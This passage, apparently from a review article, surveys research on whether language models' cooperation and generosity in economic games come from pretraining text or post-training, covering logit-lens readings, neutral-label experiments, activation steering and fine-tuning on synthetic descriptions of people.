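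Mathematics training barely changed cooperation in the Nemotron-Cascade family. This does not fit the idea that rewarding correct answers teaches models to treat games as puzzles, although DeepSeekMath's results do. The effect of such training remains unclear, since only one family points each way.

### A pull towards the word "Cooperate"

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked inside models for the source of their cooperation. They had four chat models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, and told each to be rational and maximise its own payoff. The game description also stated that the equilibrium was for both players to defect. When the models answered directly, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in every round, while Llama 3 8B cooperated in about 2% of rounds.

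To see how the models reached these choices, the researchers used the logit lens. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running set of numbers. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns those numbers into a probability for each possible next word. The logit lens applies the same calculation after every earlier layer, which shows what word the model would favour if it stopped there. The researchers compared only the words for the two actions, so a reading of 0.95 means that "Cooperate" had 95% of their combined probability.

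In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, the readings favoured "Defect" through the first 24 layers. They then shifted sharply towards "Cooperate", before moving back towards "Defect" in the final layer. The larger models showed the same late shift towards "Cooperate" but a weaker reversal.

| Model | Highest late reading for "Cooperate" | Final reading |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 0.97 | 0.82 |
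| Qwen2.5 72B, chat | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | about 0.99 | No correction |

The base model's result matters most for the post-training account. Its leaning towards "Cooperate" began earlier, passing 0.60 by layer 13, and the final layers never reversed it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the tendency exists before post-training, which restrains it in this model. They suggest that the base model absorbed it from human writing with a mostly cooperative tone. The base model's result is the closest to direct evidence for the idealised-text account, and it agrees with *CoopShift*, where the base version of the related Llama 3.1 8B also cooperated almost every time in the public goods game.

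Several details weaken the result. The researchers measured only one base model, using an earlier version of their procedure. That version drew its prompts from an unseeded random generator, and the chat model's peak was about 0.80 instead of 0.95. The prompts also left out the formatting that chat models normally receive. When the researchers let the chat model continue such a prompt, it began by repeating the request for an answer, so neither action was its most likely next word. The lens shows which of the two words the model favoured, but not that it was about to output either.

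The researchers' results contradict their claim that the final readings match how the three chat models play when they reason step by step. Llama 3 70B had the highest final reading for cooperation, yet it defected almost every time when it reasoned. The readings match the models' direct answers better, since both larger models cooperated and Llama 3 8B defected.

### What happens with neutral labels

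Lekeas and Stamatopoulos next changed how they presented the game but kept its structure. The table shows how often one of the two players cooperated.

| Version of the game | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the game's name, same action words | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Actions renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

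Removing the name had no effect on the three larger models, but replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with shapes cut their cooperation by about half or more. The late surge inside Llama 3 8B also disappeared. In six randomly generated dilemmas that used the shapes, the larger models cooperated 0% to 39% of the time.

A model that cooperates because the option is called "Cooperate" is responding to the word's good associations. Human writing probably favours that word over "Defect", so this is a limited form of learning from idealised text. A preference between two words would not make a model share money or keep a promise against its own interest. It also weakens the evidence from any experiment that used the usual labels, since the same model may look perfectly cooperative or close to indifferent depending on what the options are called.

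The labels cannot explain all the cooperation in earlier experiments. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of Gao and Raffo's games, which used neutral labels, and most models in Huynh and colleagues' climate game kept contributing without the moral language. Some models may respond to particular words, while others cooperate by default even when the labels change.

The larger models' perfect cooperation also depended on their partners. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired any of the three with Llama 3 8B, both players soon defected almost all the time. The 100% cooperation rates came from games between two cooperative models, where a conditional cooperator would also reach 100%.

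The researchers then found a direction in Llama 3 8B's activations that controlled its choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Setting the amount of this direction at one point in one layer moved the probability of "Cooperate" smoothly from 0 to 0.93, while the model's text stayed fluent. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but either can play safe by hunting a hare. Pushing the model in the "cooperative" direction made it more likely to choose the hare. When the researchers repeated their search on new prompts, they found a different direction, and setting it in the same way had little effect. The first direction clearly affects decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, but the evidence that it represents concern for others is poor.

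### Internal features that change gifts

The dictator game avoids loaded labels because the model answers with an amount. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the game in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave away 46.4% of its money on average with neutral instructions, 49.1% when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker, and 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish".

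The researchers compared the model's internal activity under the two descriptions using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many separate features, each active only on some kinds of text. They kept the 2,048 features, about 0.02% of the total, that most strongly distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one and did so across nine differently worded pairs of prompts.

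The researchers replaced the values that some of these features took under the generous prompt with their values under the selfish prompt. This lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points for features mainly active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning, and by 1.0 point for features mainly active in quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. Replacing the values of a random set of other features lowered it by 0.6 points.

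Features linked to equal splitting were mostly among those active in reasoning tasks, while features linked to self-interest appeared in both groups. This fits poorly with Li and Shirado's proposal that cooperation is a reflex and selfishness comes from reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness may depend more on deliberation than on automatic responses, although they warn that their two categories describe only when a feature is active.

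They then combined the features into a single adjustment and applied it to games they had not used to find it. The largest change they report was in the trust game, where the model decided how much to invest with another player.

| Version of the model | Share of money sent in the trust game |
|---|---|
| Adjusted towards selfishness | 2.8% |
| Unadjusted | 16.4% |
| Adjusted towards generosity | 43.2% |

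The adjustment also moved public goods contributions and ultimatum offers in the expected directions, but barely changed answers to three arithmetic puzzles. The model seems to use some of the same internal mechanisms in several games. If its generosity were only a memorised answer to the dictator game, the adjustment should not have affected the other games as it did.

But the unadjusted model was not generous in every game. It gave 46% in the dictator game, where the recipient can't return anything, but sent only 16% in the trust game, where people send about half. Even with the generous adjustment, it sent slightly less than the human average. Text-davinci-003 and several of Polachek and colleagues' models showed a similar reversal, giving more when the other player had no say.

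Zhang and colleagues did not test the base model, so the features may have come from pretraining or from post-training. They found the features by asking the model to act as a generous or a selfish person. A base model trained on novels and biographies would need to represent the difference between such people to predict what they do next. The features may therefore encode the character the model is playing. If so, post-training could change behaviour by selecting the character, without creating new features.

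### Training on descriptions of people

If text can teach a model how people behave, changing the text should change how the model treats people. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested this by giving a model new documents to read. They wrote four sets of about 12,000 synthetic articles, reports and forum threads on how people use AI assistants. The sets described the same tasks but gave users different motives: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own, or just finishing the task. For example, researchers in one set use an assistant to make scientific findings accessible to the public, while researchers in another use it to mislead funders.

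The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each set and had them play the sender in a trust game with $10. They told the copies that the other player was a person, a user of AI assistants or an AI agent, and sometimes showed them a record of that player's past exchanges. The table compares the copies that read about helpful users with those that read about exploitative ones.

| Other player and record | Read about helpful users | Read about exploitative users |
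|---|---|---|
| A person who had returned money generously ten times | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| A user of AI assistants with the same record | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| A person who had returned little ten times | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| A random device that had returned little ten times | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The distrust was specific to people. Copies that had read about exploitative users sent almost nothing to a person with a bad record, but sent most of their money when a random device with the same record decided the return. In a simulation with a shared resource, adding one such copy to each group of otherwise sustainable agents led all 15 groups to exhaust the resource. When the added copy had read about helpful users instead, 14 of the 15 groups lasted the full 12 months.

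Training on documents about people was enough to change how generously these models acted, without anyone rating their replies or rewarding them for being kind or unkind. This supports the mechanism behind the idealised text account. It does not show that ordinary training text idealises people, since the researchers wrote the documents to push the models in a chosen direction. Both Qwen3-32B and the second model they tested, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, were already chat models, so this training came after post-training.

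The results are less consistent when the models have no record of the other player. Both kinds of Qwen copy, including those trained on documents about exploitation, sent more to strangers than the original model did. Some part of the extra training other than what the documents said about people must have raised the amounts. OLMo's results were closer to what was expected. It sent a stranger $2.30 before the extra training, $3.40 after training on documents about helpful users, and $1.10 after training on documents about exploitative ones. Even $3.40 is less than the half that human senders pass on.

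However, the copies of OLMo given text about exploitative users sent less money than the other copies, even though they predicted a slightly higher return on sending all $10 ($13.20 versus $12.60). Yan and colleagues' results suggested that a model may do what it predicts people will do. Here, the text changed OLMo's behavior without lowering the return it predicted, so its behavior and predictions may depend on different parts of what it has learned.

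### Why the results differ from the common view

The belief that preference training made models nice rests mainly on large commercial chat models, but the best comparisons before and after training cover small open ones. Size matters a great deal here, since Llama 3 8B defected and Llama 3 70B cooperated in every round of the same game. Results for models with up to 8 billion parameters are therefore weak evidence about GPT-4 or Claude, whose developers may also have put far more work into shaping their character.

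The common view draws on even splits in the dictator game, considerate advice and cooperation in short games, while *CoopShift* measures cooperation over 200 rounds, in which a player who never punishes defection does badly. Post-training could make a model both more willing to share money and less willing to keep cooperating with a partner who defects. Shapira and colleagues found that post-training moved forecasts of single-round games closer to the textbook solution, which would lower cooperation without necessarily affecting gifts.

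Post-training does change answers in other tests. It probably added the bias towards inaction that Cheung and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1, and it made models worse at predicting how the people in Psych-201 behaved. Neither change is an increase in generosity.

### A test with larger pairs

Researchers could already run a better test, because Meta and Alibaba have published the base versions of all three larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested. Each base model and its post-trained version could play the same games. The dictator game should come first, because the player doesn't have to predict a partner's move and no option is called "Cooperate". The prisoner's dilemma should follow, with neutral labels for the options and their order swapped in half of the runs.

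A base model may not answer a direct question, so a researcher could present the game as an experiment transcript with the participant's choice left blank, and repeat it with several kinds of transcript. The researcher should also check that the model's answers change when the payoffs make cooperation clearly pointless or clearly profitable. This would separate base models that understand the game from those that give the same answer whatever the payoffs. The averages in *CoopShift* combine the two groups.

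An even split would suggest an effect of post-training if only the chat version made it, and an effect of the pretraining text if both versions did. If the base version's gifts changed with every new transcript, it would have no stable level of generosity, and post-training would have created one by making the model play a single character.

Such a test would not settle where the generosity of GPT-4 or Claude came from, because outsiders have no access to their base versions. OpenAI and Anthropic could compare their own models at each stage of training and publish the results.
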